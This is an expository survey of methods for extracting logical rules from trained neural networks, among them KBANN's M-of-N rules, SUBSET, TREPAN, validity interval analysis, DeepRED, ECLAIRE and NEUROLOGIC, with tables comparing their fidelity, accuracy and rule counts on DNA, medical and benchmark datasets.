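This network was the only failure of its kind among 32 trained to pass through a corridor with three doors. Six others never solved the task, and the remaining 25 yielded rules that solved it in the fewest possible steps. In blackjack, an ordinary network won 42.8% of its games, the constrained network won 42.2%, and the extracted rules, which choose actions probabilistically, won 40.8%. Most of the drop in win rate came from converting the constrained network into rules.

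### Neural Logic Networks

In Perreault and colleagues' networks, each weight lies between −1 and 1 and represents how likely a condition, or its negation, is to belong in the rule. An AND unit multiplies its output by 1 − |w| for each condition that fails, so a failed condition with weight 0.8 reduces the output to a fifth, and one with weight 0 has no effect. After training, the program sets each weight to −1, 0 or 1, whichever gives less error. The network then computes exactly the function its rules define, provided that all inputs are true or false and the biases don't adjust for unobserved facts.

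The next table compares these networks with RRL, a similar system whose output layer takes a weighted sum of its rules, and with XGBoost, a standard method whose models are hard to interpret. The F1 score balances precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset | Neural Logic Network, F1 | RRL, F1 | XGBoost, F1 | Rules, Neural Logic Network | Rules, RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 8 | 314 |
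| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 9 | 462 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 7 | 35 |
| Second MONKS problem | 79.2 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 19 | 101 |
| Adult income | 65.4 | 80.3 | 70.5 | 69 | 2,855 |

The strict logical form reduces performance very little when a few short rules describe the data, but it scores about 15 points lower than RRL on the last two datasets. On tic-tac-toe, the network found exactly the eight ways to win. On the second MONKS problem, it recovered 53% of the correct rules. Expressing "exactly two of six" takes 15 rules of six antecedents each with plain conjunctions, but only one rule in KBANN's language.

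Towell and Shavlik's results on the promoter and MONKS problems contradict Perreault and colleagues' statement that KBANN's initial knowledge could not be extracted again after training.

### Łukasiewicz networks

A unit can compute a connective of Łukasiewicz logic exactly only if its weights are suitable whole numbers (−1, 0 or 1) and its bias is the right whole number. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compares three ways to push weights to these values during training, a process called crystallization. The first combines a fast second-order training method with shortcut links around layers. The second rounds the weights whenever the network computes an answer but applies training updates to unrounded copies. The third penalizes weights that fall between the permitted values.

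The second and third methods crystallized in all ten trials on each of six datasets. The first did so in every trial on the third MONKS problem but in none on breast cancer data. Crystallized weights do not guarantee a readable formula, because a unit with many inputs may not match any single connective. The program then has to search for the closest formula.

Accuracy was low, with the best method averaging between 60% and 71% across the datasets. On the first MONKS problem it averaged 60%, whereas the programs in the original comparison had averaged 88.8% with the same number of training examples. On the second, it averaged 70.4% and the earlier programs 76.3%.

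One trial on the third MONKS problem did produce a formula that matched its network exactly, "not (body shape or jacket color)", and it was right on 97.2% of the test figures. A missing rule explains the other 2.8% better than noisy labels, the explanation Leandro gives. If the formula means "neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket", it leaves out the problem's other rule, which accepts any figure with a green jacket and a sword. Exactly 12 of the 432 figures, or 2.8%, satisfy only that rule.

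Leandro also presents a heart disease formula that uses five of 22 measurements and is 85% accurate. It came from the penalty method, which scored 60% in all ten trials in the main comparison, so the formula is not typical of the method.

### Inserting rules into constrained networks

Perreault and colleagues, like Leandro, started from random weights, so their results show that a network can end up logical, but not that it would keep rules someone had put in. Baugh and colleagues inserted rules by editing a policy for the door corridor to suit two new versions of the task and compiling it back into a network. The network solved both versions in the fewest possible steps. They left further training of the edited network for later work.

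Perreault and colleagues also reused 24 rules that their neural network had learned for telling attacks on a computer network from normal traffic. They transferred these rules to the harder task of also naming the type of attack, and pruning left 17 rules. The F1 score was 89% on the training data but only 61% on test data that included 16 new kinds of attack.

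## Extracting M-of-N rules from a network built from rules

The trained promoter network has about 3,000 links. To extract rules from it, Towell and Shavlik first treat each unit as a switch. If all activations are close to 0 or 1, each link contributes either its full weight or nothing, and a unit is on exactly when the weights of its active links add up to more than its bias. The task is then to find the combinations of inputs that turn each unit on.

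### The SUBSET method

The most direct method is to search for sets of links that are certain to exceed the bias. Saito and Nakano published such a search in 1988 and Fu another in 1991. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a baseline for their new method.

Suppose unit A has links of weight 4 from B, C and D, a link of weight −4 from E, and a bias of 6. B and C together send 8, which is enough unless E is on and brings the total down to 4. B, C and D together send 12, which is enough even when E is on. After dropping redundant rules, the search returns four:

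- A ← B, C, not E
- A ← B, D, not E
- A ← C, D, not E
- A ← B, C, D

A unit with n links has 2ⁿ sets of links, so each additional link doubles the search. In the promoter network, every unit for a DNA pattern has links from all 228 inputs, which makes about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets, too many for any program to try. To limit the search, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule, but they still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. A low limit would also work poorly on the DNA problems, because some of the original rules have many more antecedents.

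SUBSET instead limits the number of rules. At each unit, it searches for a fixed number of sets of positive links whose combined weight exceeds the bias, then for sets of negative links that could cancel each positive set. With Towell and Shavlik's settings, it extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. The original theories had 14 and 21 rules, respectively. Matching the networks more closely would have required many more rules.

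Long lists like these can hide a simple pattern. The four rules for A follow from a single rule, that A is true if at least three of B, C, D and "not E" are true. Towell and Shavlik kept finding such patterns in SUBSET's output, which led them to search for M-of-N rules directly.

### The six steps of the M-of-N method

The new method assumes that a unit's antecedents fall into groups whose members are interchangeable. Towell and Shavlik illustrate it in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* with a unit Z that has a bias of 10.9 and seven links. The links from A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and those from B, D, E and G have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.

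1. Cluster. The program keeps merging the two closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. Z's links form two groups.
2. Average. Each link takes its group's average weight, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Eliminate. The program removes any group that cannot affect the unit. The four small links add at most 4.4. If one of A, C and F is on, the total is at most 10.5, which is below the bias. If two are on, they already send 12.2. The small links therefore never matter.
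4. Re-optimize the biases. The earlier steps may have changed when a unit turns on, so the program freezes the weights and retrains only the biases. Z does not need this.
5. Extract. The program writes each unit as a rule with weights. Z is true if 6.1 times the number of true statements among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify. Where possible, the program removes the weights. Two true statements are enough and one is not, so the rule becomes "Z ← 2 of {A, C, F}".

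For this unit, the rule is exact even with the original unequal weights. However, the third step has a second part that can make rules differ from the network. The program runs all the training examples and removes any group that none of them needs, so it also removes groups that matter only for inputs missing from the training data.

The computation the method requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit. For 228 links, the cube is about 12 million, which is manageable.

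### A rule with two groups

Some units keep more than one group. One of Towell and Shavlik's examples is this rule for A:

10.0 < 5.1 × number true of {B, C, D, E} + 3.5 × number true of {X, Y, Z}

The table gives the sum for each combination. A is true where the sum exceeds 10.

| True among B, C, D, E | None of X, Y, Z | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | **10.5** |
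| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | **12.1** | **15.6** |
| 2 | **10.2** | **13.7** | **17.2** | **20.7** |
| 3 | **15.3** | **18.8** | **22.3** | **25.8** |
| 4 | **20.4** | **23.9** | **27.4** | **30.9** |

Three M-of-N rules cover all the bold entries. The first requires any two of B, C, D and E, which send at least 10.2. The second requires any one of these four and any two of X, Y and Z, which together send at least 12.1. The third requires all of X, Y and Z, which send 10.5.

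Plain conjunctions would need 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. If a unit would need more than five rules even in M-of-N form, the program leaves it as a weighted sum.

The entry 10.2 shows how averaging can change an answer. Suppose the original weights from B, C, D and E were 4.98, 5.00, 5.20 and 5.22, which are close enough to form one group with an average of 5.1. When only B and C were true, they sent 9.98, which did not exceed the bias, but the extracted rule fires in that case. Retraining the bias can move the threshold, but any threshold must treat B and C the same as D and E. Towell and Shavlik accept that rules will differ from the network in both directions unless they copy every link, mostly because the many small links that the rules leave out can add up. Mahoney and Mooney also point out that dropping weak links removes any guarantee that the rules are equivalent to the network.

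### Accuracy on the DNA problems

Towell and Shavlik compared the extracted rules with the networks and with three programs that don't use networks: EITHER, C4.5 and LINUS. C4.5 builds decision trees from the examples alone and turns them into rules. LINUS gives C4.5 extra features that indicate which conclusions of the expert's rules hold for each example. EITHER's results come from its developer's thesis, and the rest come from ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation.

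| Compared with the M-of-N rules | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| SUBSET | significantly worse | significantly worse |
| EITHER | significantly worse | not tested, because it cannot handle negation |
| LINUS | significantly worse | no significant difference |
| C4.5 | significantly worse | no significant difference |

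The M-of-N rules therefore kept the network's accuracy on both problems, while SUBSET's rules did not. But C4.5 was as accurate on splice junctions without an expert's rules or a network, so only the promoter results show a gain in accuracy from the whole cycle.

Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations for the gain on promoters. A network can adjust rules in very small steps, whereas a program that edits rules has to add or remove whole conditions. M-of-N rules may also suit the problem, since a promoter can work with a partial match.

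Baffes and Mooney (1993), in *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They rewrote EITHER as NEITHER, which can also raise or lower the number of conditions a rule requires. NEITHER starts from the expert's rules, finds the best repair for each misclassified example, applies the repair that helps most, and repeats. On promoters it was significantly more accurate than EITHER and about as accurate as KBANN, although the KBANN figures came from different splits of the data. It also ran more than ten times as fast as backpropagation. On this problem, most of the advantage over rule editing seems to come from the rule language, which a program can use without a network.

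### Size of the extracted rule sets

The M-of-N method extracted fewer rules than the expert had written, with about the same number of antecedents in total. Towell and Shavlik counted them before the simplification step, which can turn one weighted rule into as many as five. They also found that the average M-of-N rule was slightly longer than the average SUBSET rule and had more negated antecedents.

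Baffes and Mooney were less impressed, noting that KBANN's revised promoter theories had more antecedents than the original, while NEITHER's had slightly fewer. They also objected to the name "M-of-N rules" because rules with real-valued weights are not strictly M-of-N.

### Fidelity, and the examples the network got wrong

Towell and Shavlik measured how often the rules gave the same answer as the network on the training examples:

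| Problem | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The 99% must be slightly too high, because overall agreement cannot exceed its value on both kinds of example. The last column is more important. Where the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules matched its answer less often than random guessing would, which is 50% of the time on promoters and 33% on splice junctions. M-of-N also did worse than SUBSET here, although its overall fidelity was higher.

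Promoter recognition has only two possible answers, so when the network is wrong and the extracted rules disagree with it, the rules are right. This happened on nine out of ten of the network's training errors. Correcting these errors is useful if the rules serve as a classifier, but not if they are meant to explain why the network fails.

The splice-junction percentages imply that each network misclassified about 28 of its 900 training examples. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be between about 14 and 42.

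| | Rules agree with network | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 828 | 44 |
| Network wrong | 9 | 19 |

Despite their 93% fidelity, the rules would give an engineer a misleading picture of where the network goes wrong. The rules make at least 53 mistakes, and the network shares only nine of them, fewer than a third of its own 28 errors. The other 44 come from the extraction.

The disagreements might be more useful. The rules and the network differ on 63 examples, and the network is wrong on 19 of these, or 30%, compared with 3% of all examples. Checking every disagreement by hand would uncover about two thirds of the network's errors. These figures come from training examples, and the proportions could be different on new ones.

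One likely reason for the low agreement is that training reduces errors, so the examples the network still gets wrong may be ones it only narrowly misclassifies. Extraction makes many small changes to the weights, and a small change could reverse those classifications.

### The refined promoter theory

Towell and Shavlik extracted nine promoter rules from a network trained on all 106 sequences, while the expert's set had 14 rules. The first extracted rule is "promoter ← minus-10, minus-35", and the other eight give four alternative patterns for each of the two regions.

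Like the network, EITHER dropped the conformation rules, and LINUS seldom used them. Towell and Shavlik concluded that nucleotides outside the two contact regions matter less than the biological hypothesis suggests, and that machine learning can provide evidence for or against such hypotheses. The agreement among the three programs shows that the result does not depend on the extraction method, but it is weaker evidence about other promoters because the programs learned from largely the same sequences.

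The patterns that remain are much more permissive. One original rule for "minus-35" required all six letters of CTTGAC. Its counterpart requires any three of the five letters in C\*TGAC, where \* can be any nucleotide. About one random sequence in 4,096 matches the original rule at the right position, and about one in ten matches the new one. The new rule can be this loose because a promoter also has to match a "minus-10" pattern.

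Other rules keep their weights. One of those for "minus-35" adds up a score over five positions and fires if the total exceeds 10:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −36 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| −35 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| −34 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| −33 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −32 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

The sequence TTGAC scores 17.5 and matches easily. CCGAT has only three of the best letters but still matches, with a score of 12. TTGGG also has three, but its last two letters lower its score to 9, which is too low to match. All four of the expert's original patterns had C at position −32, but this rule gives T much more weight there.

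### How readable the rules are

Towell and Shavlik called the extracted rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than 3,000 links. They pointed out that biologists already used weight matrices, which look much like the table above. A biologist might therefore find the weighted rules familiar, while someone used to plain if-then rules would not.

Removing the weights does not always make a rule clear. One extracted rule for "minus-10" has two parts:

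- at least two of these hold: C at −12, A at −11, T at −7
- none of these hold: A or G at −12; C, G or T at −11; C or G at −7

The second part leaves A as the only possible letter at −11. Working through the remaining cases shows that the rule accepts exactly three patterns: TA\*\*\*T, CA\*\*\*T and CA\*\*\*A. The first is one of the expert's original patterns, so training kept that rule and added two variants. The M-of-N form hides this, and three plain rules would have been easier to read. Towell and Shavlik were not fully satisfied with the rules' readability either, and planned to look for better ways to present them.

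### Why rules can be more accurate than their network

In Towell and Shavlik's earlier tests on both DNA problems, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate on new examples than the networks they came from. Although extraction only removes and averages information, they argue that it improves accuracy by reducing overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn accidental features of its training examples.

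A DNA sequence turns on 57 of the 228 inputs, one for each position. Suppose 50 of these are irrelevant to a unit but have leftover weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Their total will typically be about 0.7 above or below zero, and could be as much as 5 in either direction. Training can adjust these small weights to fit individual examples, but on a new sequence they contribute only noise. The M-of-N method removes them and keeps the groups with large weights.

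Three observations support this. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training method to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference between the two was no longer significant. The rules' error rates on training and test examples were also closer together than the networks' were. On the artificial MONKS problems, the rules usually became fully correct with fewer examples than the network needed. In those cases, the network had already learned its training data perfectly, and its remaining errors came from weak links.

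SUBSET's rules also had similar error rates on training and test examples, but both rates were high, so a small gap by itself proves little. The experiment with the training method is stronger evidence because it directly changed the amount of overfitting.

This explanation also accounts for the fidelity figures. The rules can be more accurate than the network only if they sometimes disagree with it, so an extraction method that removes overfitting also hides that overfitting from anyone who uses the rules to find out what the network has learned.

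### Units that did not come from rules

The method relies on the network's origin in rules. Compiled units have names, start with weights in clear groups, and usually have activations close to 0 or 1. To test what happens without these advantages, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added five hidden units to the splice-junction network. Each new unit received input from a stretch of only 20 nucleotides and started with random weights near zero.

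The extra units improved both the network and the extracted rules, but they made extraction harder. They had no names, so the researchers labeled them by the stretch of DNA they covered. Some had learned the opposite of a useful feature, which filled the rules with double negatives until the researchers reversed the signs of the weights. Others had activations between 0 and 1, so the researchers had to make their sigmoids steeper during training.

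The resulting rules were short, with at most six antecedents each. They were also fairly consistent across cross-validation runs. Of the 20 antecedents in one typical set, 14 appeared in at least six of the other nine runs. Some of this overlap was to be expected, because any two runs shared 89% of their training examples.

These units were part of a compiled network that already performed most of the task. Towell and Shavlik wrote that the method's assumptions do not hold for networks with no compiled rules. M-of-N rules later fell out of use, according to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), which applied them to image networks trained in the ordinary way. Activations in such networks can take any value, so the method first sets a cut-off for each neuron, above which the neuron counts as true.

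## Extracting rules from networks that were not built from rules

The rules from the trained promoter network are readable partly because an expert had named "minus-10" and "minus-35" before training. In a network that started from random weights, the same rule might be "output ← unit 4, unit 9". Even if the rule described the network exactly, the reader would still have to find out what units 4 and 9 stand for.

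A single unit may mean almost nothing on its own, in which case Ciatto and colleagues call the representation distributed. Craven also points out that writing rules for each unit produces more rules as the network grows, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies extraction methods along five dimensions: the form of the rules, the use a method makes of the network's internal structure, any special training it requires, the quality of its rules, and the amount of computation it needs. The terms "decompositional" and "pedagogical" come from the second dimension, as does "eclectic" for mixtures of the two. The third matters here because a method that requires special training cannot be used on a network that somebody else has already trained.

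### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that learns a decision tree from a network's outputs without examining its hidden units. An ordinary tree learner runs out of examples as the tree grows. For instance, splitting 303 heart patients in half five times leaves about nine in each branch. TREPAN can generate as many new examples as it needs and use the network, called an oracle in this role, to label them.

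1. TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's answers and starts with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a further test could raise fidelity most. The score of a leaf is the share of examples that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 10% of examples and gets 40% of them wrong scores 0.04, so it comes before one that receives 40% and gets 5% wrong, which scores 0.02.
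3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach the leaf, TREPAN generates more. It draws random feature values that satisfy every test on the path to the leaf and asks the oracle for the labels.
4. It finds the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries to extend it to an M-of-N test. Each extension adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one, so "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".
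5. It stops splitting a branch when almost all the examples there very probably belong to one class, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

In the first experiments, which used four datasets and allowed at most 15 tests per tree, fidelity on new examples ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Craven's thesis raised the limits to 31 tests per tree and 10,000 examples per decision, and used six datasets. The tasks were to find protein-coding stretches of DNA, diagnose heart disease, predict the stress in English words (part of the NETtalk task), recognize promoters in a larger set of 468 sequences, diagnose telephone faults, and predict the party of members of Congress from their votes.

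| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree | Conditions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 153.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 15.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Word stress | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 87.8 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
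| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 7.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 35.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.2 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six datasets, and significantly more accurate on four. Craven deliberately chose problems on which networks do better than trees, so the results do not show that extracting a tree from a network is usually better than learning one directly from the data. TREPAN's trees vary in readability. Its tree for the promoter dataset has few tests, but they contain over 100 conditions, compared with seven in C4.5's tree.

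The telephone model was an ensemble of twenty networks with nearly 11,000 weights and biases in total. TREPAN could describe it as easily as a single network because TREPAN requires only a model's outputs.

For the four problems with two classes, these figures can also be used to calculate how many of the network's errors the tree reproduces, because the network and tree disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong. On promoters, the network is wrong on 9.4% of examples, the tree is wrong on 12.6%, and they disagree on 10.9%. The network alone is therefore wrong on about 3.9% of examples, and both are wrong on about 5.5%, which is 59% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 85% for voting and 91% for heart disease. The M-of-N rules from KBANN's promoter network reproduced only 10% of its errors, although that figure comes from training examples, on which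 a network makes few errors.

When TREPAN's trees disagree with a network, the network's output often favors one answer only slightly. Craven applied the program to a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-story building. A tree with only four tests chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. A tree extracted from a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark reached only about 80% fidelity, and adding more tests did not help. Yet trading on the tree's predictions would have earned much the same profit as trading on the network's, because the tree matched the network's strong predictions better than its weak ones.

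### How the choice of queries changes the answer

A rule's fidelity to a network depends on which inputs you count. Suppose 10 of 100 nights are both wet and freezing, and the road crew salts the road on nine of those ten and on no others. A network predicts ice when the road is wet, freezing and not salted, while a simpler proposed rule is "icy ← wet, freezing". The two disagree only on the nine salted nights, so the rule matches the network on 91 of the 100 nights but on only one of the ten wet, freezing nights.

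| How the program draws nights | Share that are wet, freezing and salted | Fidelity of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| From the real nights | 9% | 91% |
| Every combination equally often | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Each feature at its real frequency, independently | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The last method gives the most favorable figure because it treats frost and salt as independent. TREPAN uses this method but can re-estimate the frequencies at each point in the tree. Once the tree has tested for "wet" and "freezing", nine out of ten of the remaining nights are salted, so TREPAN would generate mostly salted nights there. It uses the new estimates only when they differ from the earlier ones by a statistically significant amount.

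Craven tested these choices on the six datasets. Re-estimating frequencies within the tree made almost no difference. Drawing all combinations equally often lowered fidelity on heart disease, word stress and, dramatically, telephone faults. This happened because TREPAN used its tests on cases that hardly ever occur. Using no generated examples lowered fidelity on three datasets but raised it considerably on telephone faults, where the features depend strongly on one another and many of the generated examples were therefore misleading.

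Craven measured all this on real test examples, which is the right standard for judging how the network behaves in normal use. Someone worried about rare inputs might reasonably prefer uniform sampling, even if the tree describes ordinary cases less well.

TREPAN is still a standard point of comparison. *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) compares it and several other methods with a new one, which also trains a tree on a model's predictions but lets the user weight errors on some classes more heavily than errors on others. This is useful when one class is rare and a tree could score well by ignoring it. The new method produced fewer and shorter rules on average.

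### Checking a rule with intervals

A sample of queries, however large, can miss an exception. In 1995, Sebastian Thrun published validity interval analysis, which can prove that a rule agrees with the network on every input. The method assumes the rule is wrong and looks for a contradiction. It assigns each unit an interval of possible activations and narrows these intervals by passing them forward and backward through the weights.

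The rule "if the road is salted, it is not icy" can be checked in the first road network using the ranges of the activations. The activation of "wet" always lies between 0.12 and 1, and that of "freezing" between 0 and 1. With "salted" at 1, the net input to "icy" is therefore at most 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2. The rule could fail only if this net input were above 0, so the rule holds for every input.

The method does not depend on what a hidden unit means, and the unit may take any value. Craven considered it perhaps the most general method then available, since it requires only that activations rise smoothly with net input. But he noted that it often yields overly specific rules, and that nobody had combined it with an efficient search for candidate rules.

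The excess detail arises because separate intervals do not record how units vary together. Suppose one hidden unit detects A and another detects "not A", with weights of 4 and −4 and biases of 2 and −2, and a second pair does the same for B. The activations in each pair always add up to 1. If all four units have links of weight 4 to an output with a bias of 10, the output always receives 8, which is below its bias, so it stays off. But each activation taken separately can reach 0.88, which would allow a total of 14, so the method cannot rule out that the output turns on.

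If the rule fixes A, the first pair contributes exactly 4, and the second pair would have to contribute 6. Both activations in the second pair would then have to be at least 0.62, so B would have to be above 0.6 and below 0.4 at once. The method can therefore prove "off if A" and "off if not A", but not the simpler statement that the output is always off.

### Searching inputs in order

In 2001, Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay reduced the number of input combinations that an exact search has to try. Consider a unit with a bias of 6 and weights of 5, 3 and 2 from A, B and C. Turning on another input can only raise the sum, and so can exchanging an active input for one with a larger weight. Three queries therefore settle all eight combinations:

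- A and C turn the unit on, so A and B must too, and so must all three together.
- B and C do not turn it on, so neither does B alone, C alone or no input.
- A alone does not turn it on.

The extracted rules are "on ← A, B" and "on ← A, C". If an input has a negative weight, the method uses the input's negation, which has a positive effect.

The first kind of ordering also works for a whole network if each input pushes the output in the same direction along every path, but trained networks seldom have this property. When a network lacks it, the three researchers apply the search to smaller parts of the network and then combine the rules. The combined rules may not cover everything the network does.

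In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler ask whether there is a single best program if one knows the network's answer to every possible input. They treat the network as computing T_P, as in CILP, and look for the smallest program P that gives the same function.

Without negation, making more statements true can never remove a conclusion, so each conclusion has a fixed collection of minimal sets of conditions that produce it. Each of these sets must be a rule, and no other rules are needed. The algorithm tries small sets first and skips any set that contains all the conditions of an existing rule for the same conclusion.

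With negation, there may be several equally small programs. Suppose x has these two rules:

- x ← a, b
- x ← not a, not b

Suppose x is also true when b and c are true and a is false. Either "x ← not a, c" or "x ← b, c" covers this case without causing an error elsewhere, and the resulting programs are equally long. Both describe the network equally well, but a reader could draw different conclusions from them about why x is true.

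Lehmann and colleagues tried their algorithms on a network trained with invented facts about the Loch Ness monster. Listing every input and its conclusions produced 72 rules, which they reduced to the five that had generated the training data. On the first MONKS problem, they started from the complete table of figures instead of a network and obtained four rules in a few seconds. The second problem needed 104 rules in their language, which has no "exactly two of six" condition, and their search for the smallest logic program did not finish.

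The method is exact but has to query the network on every combination of inputs. Twenty true-or-false inputs require about a million queries, and there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible promoter sequences. Lehmann and colleagues presented their results as fundamental and expected very large problems to require approximations.

### Deep networks

Decompositional methods are harder to apply to networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, first learns a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. It then learns trees that predict each condition in that tree from the layer below, and repeats this down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the lower rules into the higher ones.

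Suppose a rule has three conditions, and the layer below provides four alternative rules for each condition, every one with three conditions of its own. Substitution turns the original rule into 4³ = 64 rules with up to nine conditions each. Another layer of the same kind turns each of those into as many as 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, for a total of up to about 17 million before simplification.

ECLAIRE, which Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik published in 2021, avoids most of this growth. It also learns rules that predict the network's answer from a hidden layer. But for each rule, it labels every training example by whether it satisfies all the rule's conditions, then learns a tree that predicts this label directly from the input features, skipping the layers between.

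*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also simplifies the hidden rules. For each unit in a chosen layer and each class, the program finds the cut-off that best separates that class from the others. The score is the share of the class's examples at or above the cut-off plus the share of other examples below it, so 2 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The best-scoring units for each class become true-or-false conditions, and a decision tree combines them into rules. A final step, called grounding, expresses each condition in terms of the input.

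Geng and colleagues ran both methods on four small benchmarks, along with CGXPLAIN, a successor to ECLAIRE, and C5.0, a newer version of C4.5. They trained C5.0 on the network's predictions without generating new examples. In XOR, an artificial problem, the class depends on whether exactly one of two numbers is above one half, and eight other numbers are irrelevant. Two datasets concern breast cancer and have about 1,000 features each. MAGIC concerns telescope images of gamma rays. Each entry gives fidelity, the number of rules and the running time in seconds.

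| Dataset | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%; 1; 0.1 | 91.4%; 87.0; 6.2 | 92.4%; 3.6; 9.1 | 90.3%; 10.8; 1.2 |
| Cancer, estrogen receptor | 89.3%; 21.8; 20.3 | 94.7%; 48.3; 123.5 | 94.7%; 5.9; 462.7 | 92.7%; 5.8; 6.0 |
| Cancer, tumor type | 89.3%; 12.8; 16.1 | 89.4%; 30.0; 174.5 | 89.1%; 5.2; 285.3 | 92.0%; 3.6; 2.3 |
| MAGIC | 85.4%; 57.8; 1.9 | 87.4%; 392.2; 240.0 | 91.5%; 7.4; 44.6 | 90.8%; 6.0; 17.0 |

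NEUROLOGIC is much faster than the two other decompositional methods, with similar fidelity. Geng and colleagues' claim that NEUROLOGIC's rules are also far shorter seems mistaken. They give ECLAIRE's rules for MAGIC an average length of 1,513 conditions, although the dataset has only ten features. The figure would make sense as the total for all 392 rules, which is an average of 3.9 conditions per rule, compared with 3.6 for NEUROLOGIC.

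They then applied NEUROLOGIC to DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and 66 million parameters, which had been fine-tuned to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules based on units in the first layer classified 39% of tweets correctly. The 114 rules based on the sixth layer classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself.

Geng and colleagues did not report fidelity for this model, and two classifiers that are each right on 80.6% of tweets might agree on as few as 61%. The inputs to the sixth-layer rules are activations that the model has computed with nearly all its parameters, so the rules describe only its last step.

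To find which words each rule depended on, the program masked one word at a time and checked whether the rule stopped applying. For sadness, the sixth-layer rules depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", while the first-layer rules depended mostly on words such as "the" and "of". A classifier built from the extracted words had an F1 score of 0.50 for sadness, compared with 0.30 for a standard emotion dictionary. The score still suggests that translating the rules from hidden units into words lost much of what the model does.

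Odense and Garcez had found a similar contrast between layers in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. They described each neuron by an M-of-N rule over the previous layer and looked for the rules that best balanced error and complexity. They did not combine rules across layers to express them in terms of the input. In the final layer, rules that used as few as three of 128 units were often more than 99% accurate. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate, and they concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic.

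### Are decompositional methods more faithful?

Craven tested whether a method that reads a network's weights follows the network more closely than one that only queries it, by applying a version of the M-of-N method and TREPAN, respectively, to the same networks. The networks started from random weights, but a penalty during training pulled their weights into clusters, as the M-of-N method requires.

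| | M-of-N rules | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, word stress | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| Fidelity, promoters | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Conditions, word stress | 661.9 | 71.7 |
| Conditions, promoters | 119.6 | 119.7 |

TREPAN had higher fidelity on both problems, and the difference was significant on promoters. By the earlier calculation, its promoter trees reproduced 66% of the network's errors, against 53% for the M-of-N rules. Craven found that the M-of-N rules were about as accurate with or without the clustering penalty, so the method worked better on ordinary networks than Towell and Shavlik had expected.

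In the benchmarks by Geng and colleagues, by contrast, ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than C5.0 on all four datasets, though the difference on tumor type was only 0.1 points. The tumor-type dataset is also a poor test, because always predicting the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time, more often than any of the four rule sets.

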